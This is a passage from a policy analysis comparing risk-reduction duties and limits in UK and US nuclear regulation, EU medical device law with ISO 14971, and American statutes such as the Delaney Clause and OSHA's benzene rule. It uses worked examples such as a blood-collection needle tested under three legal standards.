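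Regulators may also consider a nuclear plant's usefulness when judging whether it should continue to operate. According to the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, they have sometimes done this using the word "trouble" from the old formula of money, time or trouble. This goes some way towards weighing the whole value of an activity, which the reasonably practicable test does not normally do.

The draft principles are stricter about short periods of high risk. Suppose a repair raises the yearly rate of fatal risk to 1 in 1,000 for one month, and the rate is 1 in 100,000 for the other eleven. The average over the year is about 1 in 11,000, just inside the upper level. ONR does not let an operator rely on such averaging alone. The operator must justify the risk during that month, monitor the plant closely and, where it can, have a way to reverse what it has done. ONR also warns inspectors about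 operators who repeatedly extend a temporary period because they have not finished the work.

The upper boundary is firmest before a plant opens. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor without a licence from ONR, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. The operator must therefore produce the evidence, and ONR can refuse a licence without closing a working plant. HSE reasons similarly about new housing near chemical plants. It advises against most significant developments where a resident's yearly risk of death would be above 1 in 100,000, which is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public. HSE explains that refusing permission for unbuilt homes costs little compared with fixing similar risks where people already live.

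The quantities that the law limits are also the easier ones to check. An employer can monitor a worker's dose during the year and move the worker to other duties before the dose reaches 20 mSv. Nobody can observe an accident frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year at a single plant, so the operator has to calculate it from the failure rates of components and people. In 1988 HSE put the chance of an uncontrolled release through plant failure at about 1 in a million a year. The calculation left out factors that nobody could then quantify, including some human errors, so HSE estimated that the true figure was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. It reported in 1992 that better methods covered many of these factors. But analysts still could not predict how often operators would badly misunderstand the state of a plant, as they did at Three Mile Island, because such errors are too rare to provide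 enough data.

### Raising the lower boundary

Under the current British principles, inspectors should stop pressing for improvements once a Basic Safety Objective is met, but the law still requires operators to take any further measure that is reasonably practicable. The taskforce found that operators and inspectors still treat the objectives as targets, because the principles also describe them as reflecting modern standards and expectations. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the harm from radiation had barely changed. The taskforce calls this a ratchet, in which each improvement raises what inspectors expect next.

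The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* supports this with examples from the British assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The design put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is normal for such reactors. Some inspectors objected because Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor, did not lift fuel more than 30 centimetres. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense. In another case the designers added costly air filters that reduced exposure by only a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

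The reasonably practicable test, properly applied, would probably have ruled out those filters. At HSE's current value for a death, doubled for cancer, preventing 1 mSv of exposure is worth about £226. A ten-thousandth of the public limit is 0.0001 mSv, so the filters were worth about 2 pence a year for each person they protected. Even with a disproportion factor of 10 and 10,000 neighbours, the operator would have had to spend only about £2,300 a year. The example is good evidence that people in the industry neglect the cost side of the test, but not that the test demands too much.

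In Recommendation 6, the taskforce asked the government to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, because the boundary depends on how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear power. For example, one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, a benefit that regulators cannot take into account in individual decisions. Under the same recommendation, ministers would direct the regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as low enough to satisfy the duty, unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. In Recommendation 7, the taskforce asked the regulators to revise their numerical targets to fit the new definitions and international practice. It wanted both recommendations carried out by June 2026.

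The UK government responded more cautiously in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March. It agreed that the 0.02 mSv figure was too conservative, but promised an independent expert panel to define the terms by June instead of issuing a direction. It said it would act further if this did not achieve what the taskforce intended. In response to Recommendation 8, it also planned to define gross disproportion in legislation. It did not change the legal dose limits, the linear no-threshold model or the three-zone framework.

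ONR published its draft before the panel had reported to it. In its consultation document of 27 July 2026, ONR said it would update its risk framework once it had the panel's findings (ONR, 2026). The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR expects the final version in December 2026 (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). By mid-September, ONR and the Environment Agency had also told ministers what they were changing to speed up licensing, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

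The draft renames the Basic Safety Objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels" to make clear that they guide inspectors and are not targets for operators. It also raises several of them. In normal operation, the level rises from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year for people living near a site, and from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv a year for employees who do not work with radiation. For faults that designers must plan for, the level for people off the site rises from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv. The extra 0.08 mSv a year for people living near a site is about the dose from one transatlantic flight.

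ONR chose the 0.1 mSv level after considering likely doses around existing and modern plants and how accurately they can be measured. It no longer derives the level from a risk of death. The draft still places the broadly acceptable boundary at a risk of death of 1 in a million a year, but under the linear no-threshold model 0.1 mSv corresponds to 1 in 200,000 and 0.5 mSv to 1 in 40,000. ONR could point to the model's uncertainty at low doses, but the government has said it will keep the model.

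Under the draft, inspectors should not seek improvements below a focus level if the risk estimate is credible. That condition is fairly easy to meet for routine emissions, which operators can monitor, but much harder for accidents. If an operator calculates a neighbour's risk at 1 in a million and the estimate is 100 times too low, the true risk is 1 in 10,000, at the top of the tolerable region, and inspectors would have stopped asking for improvements.

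ONR has some protection against this mistake because its inspectors, like HSE's, may concentrate on the hazard when the risk is uncertain. Under the draft, a low risk figure is also not enough for the worst radioactive releases. The safety case should help to show that such a release is physically impossible, or that safety measures make it extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence".

### The American proposal to delete ALARA

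The ICRP's system of protection has three principles:

- Justification: nobody should adopt a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it does more good than harm.
- Optimisation: operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account.
- Dose limitation: no individual's dose may exceed the prescribed limits.

Justification concerns whether an activity should take place. ALARA is a best-effort duty, which ONR treats as broadly equivalent to the British duty. The limits protect individuals who might otherwise bear too much of the risk. To help with optimisation, the ICRP also recommends dose constraints, which are planning levels set below the limits. The highest constraint it recommends for public exposure from a single source is 0.3 mSv a year, which allows for exposure from other sources.

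The United States has used a similar system since 1991, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its radiation rules largely on ICRP recommendations from 1977. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from those rules, in response to an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. The order directed the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model and to consider adopting "determinate radiation limits". It also set a goal of increasing American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The NRC adds that the energy demands of technologies such as artificial intelligence make the reform urgent.

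The NRC gives two main reasons for the change. It regards ALARA as based on the linear no-threshold model, which it thinks may lead to excessive precautions at low doses. It also says that the current standards leave too much to subjective judgement and can be enforced selectively or inconsistently, so companies cannot easily tell what they must do.

The scientific argument depends on how wrong the model is. If doses below some threshold do no harm, reducing them further wastes money. But if the model overstates the harm, say by a factor of two, each reduction is worth half as much and ALARA requires fewer of them. The duty still makes sense as long as there is some risk below the limit, even if that risk isn't exactly proportional to dose. The argument from legal certainty has force whether or not the model is right, because an operator can check that a dose is below a numerical limit but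 can never be sure an inspector will agree it has done everything reasonable.

The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach" that combines fixed thresholds below the limits with methods for managing doses. For radioactive effluents, the liquids and gases that a plant discharges, it would introduce a revised threshold or constraint. This is meant to keep discharges well below the public dose limit while giving operators more flexibility and less paperwork.

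Other parts of the proposal would make the limits themselves more flexible. Workers could exceed certain annual limits under a "planned occupational dose limit extension" if their employer took specified steps and their doses stayed within multi-year limits. The NRC could allow case-by-case variances from the public dose limits where operators had adequate controls. A five-year assessment of doses would replace the current criteria for reporting unplanned overexposures. The NRC would accept doses of up to 10 rem (100 mSv) in analyses of design-basis accidents, which are the accidents a plant's safety systems must handle. It would retire older standards that required some doses to stay "well within" a limit or at a "small fraction" of it.

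These changes fit poorly with the NRC's case for legal certainty. Replacing "well within" with a number removes a judgement, but case-by-case variances add one to the limits, and protection would depend more on those limits once ALARA was gone.

In its draft analysis, the NRC expects modest savings of about $10.5 million a year, with about $9.53 million going to industry, $704,000 to the NRC and $244,000 to the state regulators that share its work. Under the linear no-threshold model, and with each death valued at $10 million, a rise of 21 sieverts a year in the total dose to everyone affected would cancel the savings. This is equivalent to an extra 1 mSv a year for each of 21,000 people. The ICRP's caution about adding up small doses applies to this estimate, and the NRC doubts the model behind it. Even so, the financial case seems weak unless doses rise very little or the harm is much smaller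 than the model implies.

Critics say the standards should be stricter. In *Radiation Protection*, published on an anti-nuclear campaign site, Webb (2026) argues that recent evidence shows the existing standards underestimate the risks to workers and the public. Webb reports that unions and health and environmental groups are urging other governments not to follow the United States. Some of this overstates the American position, since the executive order told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, not to abandon it. The ICRP's continued support for the model is a more substantial objection. The British government, which also wants cheaper nuclear power, still calls the model the best tool available.

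On 26 November 2026 the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, asked the ICRP and national regulators to adopt a simpler approach to very low doses that is proportionate to the risk.

The NRC allowed 45 days for public comment on its proposal. The agency says its rules would still provide "adequate protection", the basic standard of American nuclear law. ALARA remains a requirement until a final rule removing it takes effect.

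### When one half of the system weakens

If the best-effort duty were removed and the limits kept, any exposure up to the limits would be lawful. HSE reported in 1992 that the average dose at British power stations had usually been below 2 mSv a year. If 1,000 workers each receive 2 mSv a year, their annual total is 2 sieverts, which on the linear no-threshold model causes one fatal cancer every ten years. If each received today's legal limit of 20 mSv a year, there would be one every year. Doses would probably not rise that far, because modern designs expose workers less and employers have other reasons to protect their staff. The American proposal would also keep some thresholds below the limits. But the law would no longer require employers to take a cheap precaution simply because it was worth taking.

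The duty also gives a margin of safety in case the limit is wrong. When HSE revised its figures in 1992, it had to allow for a recent increase in the estimated harm from each unit of radiation. If that estimate doubles, a worker at a limit of 20 mSv faces a risk of 1 in 500, twice what HSE tolerates, while a worker at 2 mSv faces a risk of 1 in 5,000, still well below the tolerated level.

Without dose limits, operators would still have a duty to make worthwhile improvements, but a few people may bear a very large risk for everyone else's benefit. Suppose ten experienced workers could carry out a repair by taking 100 mSv each, a total of 1,000 mSv, while 80 less practised workers sharing the job would take 15 mSv each, a total of 1,200 mSv. Under a rule that only minimised total harm, the ten would do the work, and each would face a 1 in 200 chance of a fatal cancer from the dose. A 20 mSv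 limit prevents this but raises the total dose. The American dose extension would allow the dose to be concentrated somewhat more on the experienced workers, within whatever multiyear limits applied.

Britain is keeping its legal dose limits and the duty to reduce doses below them. The main change is that inspectors will enforce this duty less at low doses. For routine emissions, this probably reduces safety only slightly, because the doses are small and operators can monitor them. An older and more serious weakness in the British system is that ONR can choose whether to close a reactor with an intolerable accident risk.

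## Medical devices in Europe: reducing risk "as far as possible"

European medical device law, like nuclear safety law, combines a duty to reduce risk with a test of the risk that remains, but both the duty and the test differ from those in nuclear law. Manufacturers must reduce risk "as far as possible", which some officials have read as ruling out any consideration of cost. The remaining risk must then be acceptable when weighed against the device's benefits, but the law sets no general numerical limit. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it writes itself.

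A single numerical risk limit would be hard to choose for medical devices, because they range from sticking plasters and syringes to pacemakers, body scanners and medical apps. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would reform the current rules, cites an estimate of two million different kinds on the world market.

### How ISO 14971 works

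ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It sets out a process for manufacturers to follow but does not specify how safe a device must be. The 2007 edition explicitly leaves the decision about acceptable risk to the manufacturer.

A company that makes needles for taking blood, for example, first sets criteria for acceptable risk, which usually combine the severity of a harm with its probability. It might accept needle-stick injuries to nurses if they happen in no more than 1 in 20,000 uses. It then lists the hazards (such as a contaminated point), the situations that expose people to them (a nurse carrying a used needle to the bin) and the harm that could follow (an infection). It estimates each risk and compares it with the criteria. If the needle injures a nurse in 1 in 10,000 uses, the risk is twice what the company accepts, so it must reduce the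 risk.

The standard lists three kinds of risk control in order of priority: making the design itself safe, adding protective measures such as a guard or an alarm, and giving users safety information. After applying controls, the company estimates the risk again. If the risk still fails the criteria and further control is not practicable, the company may examine whether the medical benefits outweigh it. The company then judges all the remaining risks together. After the device goes on sale, it collects reports from users, which may show that its estimates were wrong.

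The outcome depends heavily on the criteria. A rival that accepts one injury in 5,000 uses could sell the same needle without a guard, and both companies would have followed the standard.

### What a harmonised standard does

EU product laws usually set broad safety requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks a European standards body, such as the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), to write or adopt a standard that supports a particular law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise. Manufacturers may ignore the standard, but they must then show another way that they comply with the law.

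The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. European editions of international standards therefore carry extra annexes (ZA, ZB and so on) that compare the standard with those requirements. The dispute over ISO 14971 was about these annexes.

### The 2012 annexes

Until 2021, three EU directives governed medical devices, and ISO 14971 was the accepted way to manage risk under them. In November 2010 the Commission formally objected to several harmonised standards, including ISO 14971. CEN responded with a new European edition, *Medical devices* (2012), which left the text of the standard unchanged but rewrote its annexes. The new annexes listed seven "content deviations", points where the standard departed from the directives or might seem to.

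One deviation concerned negligible risks, which ISO 14971 allowed manufacturers to discard. According to the annexes, the directives required manufacturers to reduce every risk, however small, and to weigh all the risks together against the device's benefit. Small risks are worth counting because they add up. If a device has 200 separate hazards, each with a 1 in a million chance of seriously injuring someone per use, the total chance is about 1 in 5,000. A manufacturer that discarded each hazard as negligible would miss this. But the requirement to keep reducing each small risk leaves no equivalent of the British broadly acceptable region.

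Under the annexes, a manufacturer also could not apply its own criteria for acceptable risk until it had reduced all risks as far as possible and weighed them against the benefit. The needle company therefore could not stop at one injury in 20,000 uses just because its policy accepted that rate, and its rival could not use a laxer policy to justify leaving out the guard.

The most contentious deviation concerned cost. The guidance in ISO 14971 mentioned reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the British test. According to the annexes, the directives required reduction "as far as possible", regardless of economic considerations, so manufacturers and their certifiers could not use cost to justify leaving out a safety measure.

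The other four deviations kept manufacturers from stopping risk reduction early. Manufacturers always had to weigh overall risk against benefit, even if they already considered the risk acceptable. They had to apply all three kinds of control unless an extra one would not improve safety. They also had to treat safe construction as part of safe design, and could not count warnings to users as risk reduction.

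The annexes were informative, so they explained the law without creating new duties. If CEN had read the directives correctly, manufacturers had for years been under the duties the annexes described, and the standard they relied on had never fully met them.

### The certifiers' reply

Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from a notified body before they can sell in the EU. Notified bodies are independent certifiers, mostly private companies such as TÜV Süd and BSI, which national governments designate for this work. They had to decide what the new annexes meant for the devices they were checking, and they set out their interpretation in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014).

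The paper's main objection is that a strict reading gives manufacturers no point at which to stop reducing risk and start selling. An engineer can nearly always add another backup battery or layer of insulation, and if each addition makes the device slightly safer, the literal duty never ends. The paper also warns that such devices could become too expensive for many patients. This is also a safety concern, because a patient who cannot get a device may suffer more from the untreated illness than from the device's risks.

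The group also made a legal argument based on the main directive's introductory recitals, which said that any reference to "minimizing" or "reducing" risk must take account of technical and economic considerations "compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety". This is strong evidence against the claim that cost was wholly irrelevant, because it deals directly with the disputed words. But it does not establish the British test, because it does not say how expensive a measure must be before a manufacturer may refuse it.

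The paper then proposed a way to decide when to stop. If death or a serious deterioration in health was unlikely, the manufacturer should treat the risk as acceptable. Otherwise it had to reduce the risk until it reached an end point, such as one of these:

- The device had the safety measures that a harmonised standard specified for its category.
- If no harmonised standard existed, the device met another recognised standard or publication.
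- If no such publication existed, the manufacturer had found the best means of reducing the risk and met its own criteria, based on past data, best medical practice and the state of the art.
- Further measures would not improve safety.

If the risk was still unacceptable, the manufacturer had to show that the medical benefit outweighed it.

Standards for particular products make good end points because a committee writes them, not the company that has to comply. The general standard for electrical medical equipment, for instance, limits the current that may leak through a direct connection to a patient's heart to 10 microamperes in normal use. British inspectors rely on recognised good practice for similar reasons. But a new type of device may have no such standard, in which case the manufacturer has to write its own criteria.

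Other parts of the paper restore much of the discretion that the annexes removed. The paper assumes that "risk" in the directives means "unacceptable risk" in ISO 14971, so a duty to reduce every risk becomes a duty to reduce only the unacceptable ones. It also gives no figure for "unlikely". An implant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing fatally is unlikely to kill any particular patient, but it would kill about 100 people if 100,000 received it.

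The paper says manufacturers must not trade safety against business interests, but asks them only to document the criteria they used to decide when to stop reducing risk. It does not explain how to tell a legitimate economic consideration from an illegitimate one.

Twelve of the eighteen members of the working group that drafted these proposals came from manufacturers or their trade associations, and the other six came from notified bodies. The Commission had not accepted the paper, as noted on its cover, so it was only guidance.

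### The definition in the 2017 Regulation

In 2017, EU legislators replaced the directives with two regulations, one for medical devices in general and one for diagnostic tests on samples such as blood. The general one, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), has applied since May 2021. Its safety requirements are in Annex I, where Section 2 defines the disputed phrase as reducing risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio".

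This definition gives manufacturers a point at which to stop reducing risk. For example, lowering the radiation dose of an X-ray machine reduces the patient's risk of cancer but also makes the image less clear. Below some dose, the harm from missing treatable tumours would outweigh the benefit of less radiation, so the manufacturer should stop lowering the dose at that point.

The definition does not mention cost, even though many safety measures are expensive without making a device any less useful. Section 8 of Annex I refers to benefits that arise from the device's performance in normal use, which suggests that only benefits to the people who use it count. That wording gives little support to a manufacturer who argues that a higher price reduces the benefit because fewer patients get the device. Cost can still matter indirectly, because Section 4 requires safety measures to take account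 of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and measures that nobody has found affordable rarely become part of it.

Like the 2012 annexes, the Regulation covers small risks, since Section 8 requires manufacturers to minimise all known and foreseeable risks. It is less clear about discretion over which risks are acceptable. Section 4 requires manufacturers to manage risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged acceptable", but it does not specify who judges this. Sections 1 and 8 add that risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. The EU's AI Act reuses some of this wording.

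A manufacturer therefore has two separate duties. It must keep reducing risk until further reduction would do more harm than good, and the risk that remains must also be acceptable.

### What the current standard covers

The third edition of ISO 14971, published in December 2019, keeps the same basic process but adds a definition of benefit and requires manufacturers to decide in advance how they will evaluate the overall residual risk. Most of the guidance moved to a separate document, ISO/TR 24971, which allows a manufacturer to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, as low as reasonably achievable, or as far as possible without harming the benefit-risk ratio. Only the last of these matches the Regulation, so a company that uses the British "reasonably practicable" test elsewhere needs a different policy for Europe.

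CEN's 2021 amendment, known as A11, added annexes that compare the standard with the two 2017 regulations. It did not change the standard itself or repeat the list of seven deviations. The Commission cited the amended standard in the Official Journal in 2022, so the standard again gives manufacturers who follow it a presumption of conformity.

The presumption mainly covers the process, including planning, finding hazards, estimating and controlling risks, and learning from devices in use. The standard does not set acceptable levels of risk, and it does not cover how to design a particular device or prove that it works. According to the amendment, a manufacturer's policy on acceptable risk must comply with the Regulation. A manufacturer can therefore follow every step of ISO 14971 and still break the law if its criteria for acceptable risk are too lax.

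### One needle under three tests

Suppose the needle company sells 10 million needles a year. At one injury in every 10,000 uses, they injure 1,000 nurses a year. Most of these injuries need only blood tests, but a few cause serious infections, so assume that preventing an injury is worth €1,000 on average. The company's engineers propose three measures, each in addition to the one before:

- A sliding guard would cost €500,000 a year and prevent 800 injuries.
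- A needle that retracts automatically would cost another €5 million a year and prevent 150 of the remaining 200.
- A shorter needle would prevent 40 of the last 50, even allowing for repeat attempts. But it would miss the vein in one patient in 20, or 500,000 patients a year, and compensating hospitals at €5 a time would cost the company €2.5 million.

Under the British test with a disproportion factor of 10, the company must spend up to €8 million on the guard, €1.5 million on retraction and €400,000 on the shorter needle. It must therefore fit the guard, but may refuse the other two.

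The literal 2012 reading requires all three, because each is possible and prevents injuries. The company's best argument against having to use the shorter needle would be that the directives separately require a device to perform as its manufacturer intends.

Under the 2017 definition, the company must fit the guard and, it appears, the retraction mechanism, because neither makes the needle worse at taking blood. It can reject the shorter needle, because 500,000 failed attempts are a large loss to weigh against 40 injuries.

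| Measure | Extra cost a year | Injuries prevented a year | British test, factor of 10 | Literal 2012 reading | 2017 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding guard | €500,000 | 800 | Required | Required | Required |
| Automatic retraction | €5 million | 150 | Optional | Required | Required |
| Shorter needle | €2.5 million | 40 | Optional | Required | Optional |

The "ratio" in the 2017 definition cannot mean benefit divided by risk. With the first two measures in place, the company's needles take 200,000 successful samples for every injury. The shorter needle would raise that to 950,000, because it would cut injuries by 80% and successful first attempts by only 5%. Dividing benefit by risk would therefore favour the shorter needle, and would favour almost any sacrifice of benefit once the risk was close to zero. The definition makes sense only if manufacturers compare the benefit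 they would lose with the harm they would prevent.

A real needle company would have more room to refuse automatic retraction than the table suggests. For needle-stick injuries, Section 11.1 of Annex I requires reduction "as far as possible and appropriate", and the company might argue that a €5 million mechanism is not appropriate. If its competitors sold only guarded needles, it could also argue that the guard was the state of the art. Certifiers who followed the 2014 paper would probably accept the guard if a recognised standard required nothing more.

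### Whether the benefit-risk test is a hard limit

The benefit-risk test resembles a hard limit in that a manufacturer can fail it even after doing everything possible to reduce the risk. Suppose an implant kills 1 in 100 patients and nobody knows how to make it safer. Under the British duty alone, the manufacturer would have done enough. Under the Regulation, it may sell the implant only if the benefits justify that risk, and its own costs don't count in that judgment. The benefits might justify the risk for patients who would otherwise probably die within a year, but not for patients with mild back pain.

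If *R* is the risk that remains and *B* is the benefit, the condition is

*R* ≤ *L*(*B*)

where *L*(*B*) is the most risk that is acceptable for that benefit. In the nuclear system the limit does not rise with the benefit, except that regulators sometimes consider a plant's usefulness. A variable limit makes sense when the same patient bears the risk and receives the benefit. It is harder to defend for needles, where nurses bear much of the risk and patients receive the benefit. Section 1 of Annex I weighs risks to users against benefits to patients, and nothing in it caps an individual nurse's risk in the way that a dose limit caps a radiation worker's.

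A larger difference is that the manufacturer estimates *R* and *B* and also proposes *L*. Even the strictest wording in Annex I allows this. Some products covered by the Regulation, such as coloured contact lenses, have no medical purpose, so there is no medical benefit to weigh. Section 9 requires them to present no risk at all, or no more than the "maximum acceptable risk" consistent with a high level of protection. But under draft EU specifications for these products (copy from the German industry association Pharma Deutschland, 2022), the manufacturer's top management defines the policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk. The policy must take account of the state of the art and the known concerns of interested parties.

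For most of the lowest-risk devices, nobody outside the company checks these judgements before sale. For other devices, a notified body does. If it checks only that the device meets the manufacturer's criteria, the limit is whatever the manufacturer chose. The limit can stop a product if the notified body also rejects criteria that are too lax. The 2014 paper told certifiers to check both that risks had reached an acceptable level, in the paper's sense, and that the manufacturer had weighed the overall risk against the benefit. They did most of this checking by inspecting the manufacturer's documents. Notified bodies also earn fees from the manufacturers they assess, and manufacturers can choose among them, so a strict one risks losing business.

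The system is stronger because the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. A manufacturer that needs a certificate cannot sell without one, so a device should stay off the market if the evidence does not show that its benefits outweigh its risks. National authorities can also investigate a device on sale if they suspect it poses an unacceptable risk, and can have it withdrawn or recalled. These authorities did not write the criteria and do not depend on the manufacturer for fees, but they usually act only after some sign of a problem.

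Annex I contains one numerical threshold that manufacturers do not set themselves. Invasive devices and certain others may contain more than 0.1% by weight of substances that cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm only if the manufacturer justifies it. The manufacturer must estimate exposure, analyse the alternatives and explain why they would be unsuitable for maintaining the device's performance or benefit-risk ratio. The price of a substitute is not among the listed grounds. A good justification overrides the threshold, so it is not a hard limit, but manufacturers cannot avoid the need for a justification by choosing a more lenient figure.

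The benefit-risk test therefore has the form of a hard limit, but it works as one only where what is acceptable is decided by someone other than the manufacturer, such as a standards committee, a demanding certifier or a public authority. A new kind of device may have no product standard and little history of use, so the limit depends mostly on the certifier.

### The current reform

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of both regulations that would leave the test unchanged. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would amend Annex I of the general Regulation only on nanomaterials, human and animal tissues, computer security and product information. They would keep the definition of "as far as possible" and the requirement that residual risk be acceptable.

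The proposal would, however, reduce outside checking. For low-to-medium and medium-to-high risk devices, notified bodies would assess the technical documents of one representative device, which could stand for a manufacturer's entire portfolio. The five-year limit on certificates would end, although notified bodies would review them periodically. Notified bodies could carry out surveillance audits as rarely as every two years if there were no safety issues, and would need a specific cause for unannounced audits. Some devices, including some software, would also move to lower risk classes.

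The European Commission estimates that its measures would save more than €3 billion a year. Its evaluation found that the 2017 rules had made devices safer, but at high and often disproportionate cost, and that some innovative and niche devices had become less available. The notified bodies had warned of this harm to patients in 2014. But the costs the Commission describes come mainly from certification and clinical evidence, not from safety features, so they provide little evidence about whether the duty to reduce risk is too strict.

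Some of the changes could make the certifiers, called notified bodies, more independent. The Commission would gain the power to set their fees, and teams that include experts from other countries would help monitor them at least every two years. Notified bodies would no longer undergo a full reassessment every five years.

The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The whole Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). If the Commission's changes become law, manufacturers will keep the same duties, but outsiders will less often examine the criteria manufacturers use to judge their own devices acceptable.

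## American statutes that set cost aside, and how courts read them

European device law leaves it unclear whether a manufacturer may refuse a safety measure because of its cost. American courts have dealt with a similar uncertainty in laws on food additives, workplaces, air pollution and nuclear power. These laws require agencies to protect health but do not instruct them to weigh that protection against its cost. The problem became acute with carcinogens, because scientists often could not identify a risk-free dose. An agency that took its duty literally might have had to ban all exposure and close whole industries. The courts enforced the literal wording for food additives. In the other three areas, they decided that safety does not mean zero risk and determined where agencies could consider cost.

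### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to the food law in 1958, bans food additives that cause cancer. Congress added a version for colours in 1960, and a third version covers animal drugs. The 1960 version forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a colour that it has found to cause cancer "in man or animal". The ban depends on the hazard, not the risk, so a dye that gives rats tumours at very high doses is illegal however little of it reaches people.

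In 1986 the FDA tried to make an exception for two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19. It approved them for externally applied cosmetics, although it accepted that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated a user's lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and relied on the *de minimis* doctrine, the principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles. It proposed to treat any lifetime risk below 1 in a million the same way.

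Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the judges assumed that the figures were right and agreed that the risks were trivial. According to the industry, eating one peanut that contains the permitted level of a natural mould poison every 250 days carries nine times the risk of the red dye. The court still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance".

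The two risks differed more than the FDA's description suggests. If all roughly 240 million people then living in the United States had used the orange dye throughout their lives, the chance of it causing even one cancer would have been about 1 in 80. The same use of the red dye might have caused about 27 cancers.

The court relied mainly on the wording. A neighbouring provision on other hazards requires the FDA to consider probable exposure and several other factors, so Congress knew how to grant discretion. Congress had also rejected scientists' proposal to exempt minute amounts. Arthur Flemming, then the health secretary, testified that nobody could say how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. He thought officials should have discretion only in deciding whether a substance causes cancer. If science later made it possible to set safe doses, the government would ask Congress to change the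 law.

An absolute rule can make products more dangerous, even though little seemed to be lost by applying one to dyes, which Delaney said had no value except "so-called eye appeal". The D.C. Circuit gave the example of a manufacturer that cannot use a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million and switches to a toxic but non-carcinogenic dye with a risk of 1 in 10 million. The law might allow the second dye, although it is twice as risky.

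A court also applied the clause to pesticides, which mattered more to the food supply. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin as carcinogens, but it kept the rules that allowed their residues in foods such as raisins and tomato products because it considered the risk negligible. According to the congressional auditors at GAO, that generally meant an added lifetime risk of 1 in a million or less. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the EPA's decision aside. The EPA argued that Congress had not meant to treat pesticides so rigidly. The court replied that Delaney had proposed his clause largely because the FDA had allowed small residues of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, and that he had wanted that door "slammed shut and locked".

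Under the ruling, the clause could ban one pesticide and permit a more dangerous one. It did not cover raw crops, and residues from raw crops were allowed in processed food if processing did not make them more concentrated. The Supreme Court left the ruling in place, and EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might be banned as a result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, who had run the EPA, warned that farmers might replace them with more harmful ones.

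The Ninth Circuit had said that any change was up to Congress. In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" for both raw and processed food.

The clause still covers other additives, colours and animal drugs. The Justice Department (1995) advised that the FDA could not treat a detectable residue of a carcinogenic animal drug as "no residue" merely because the risk was insignificant. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and some medicines, because it had caused cancer in male rats. The FDA said the hormonal process that caused the rats' tumours does not occur in humans, but the clause has no exception for such cases. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug manufacturers until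 January 2028.

Even a ban that leaves officials no discretion depends on somebody to start the process. The FDA had ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990 because of the cancers in rats, but it left the approval for food in place for another 35 years and acted only after health and consumer groups petitioned it in 2022.

### Benzene and the duty to find a significant risk

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 is less absolute than the Delaney Clause. For toxic substances in the workplace, the labour secretary must set the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible," that no employee will suffer "material impairment" of health. The original bill referred to "any" impairment. The Senate changed the word to "material" after Senator Peter Dominick asked how employers could meet that requirement in Florida, where mosquitoes bite people at work.

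The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets these standards for the secretary, had a general policy on carcinogens. The agency presumed that no level of exposure was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as it thought industry could manage. In 1978 it applied this policy to benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia, and cut the limit from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm.

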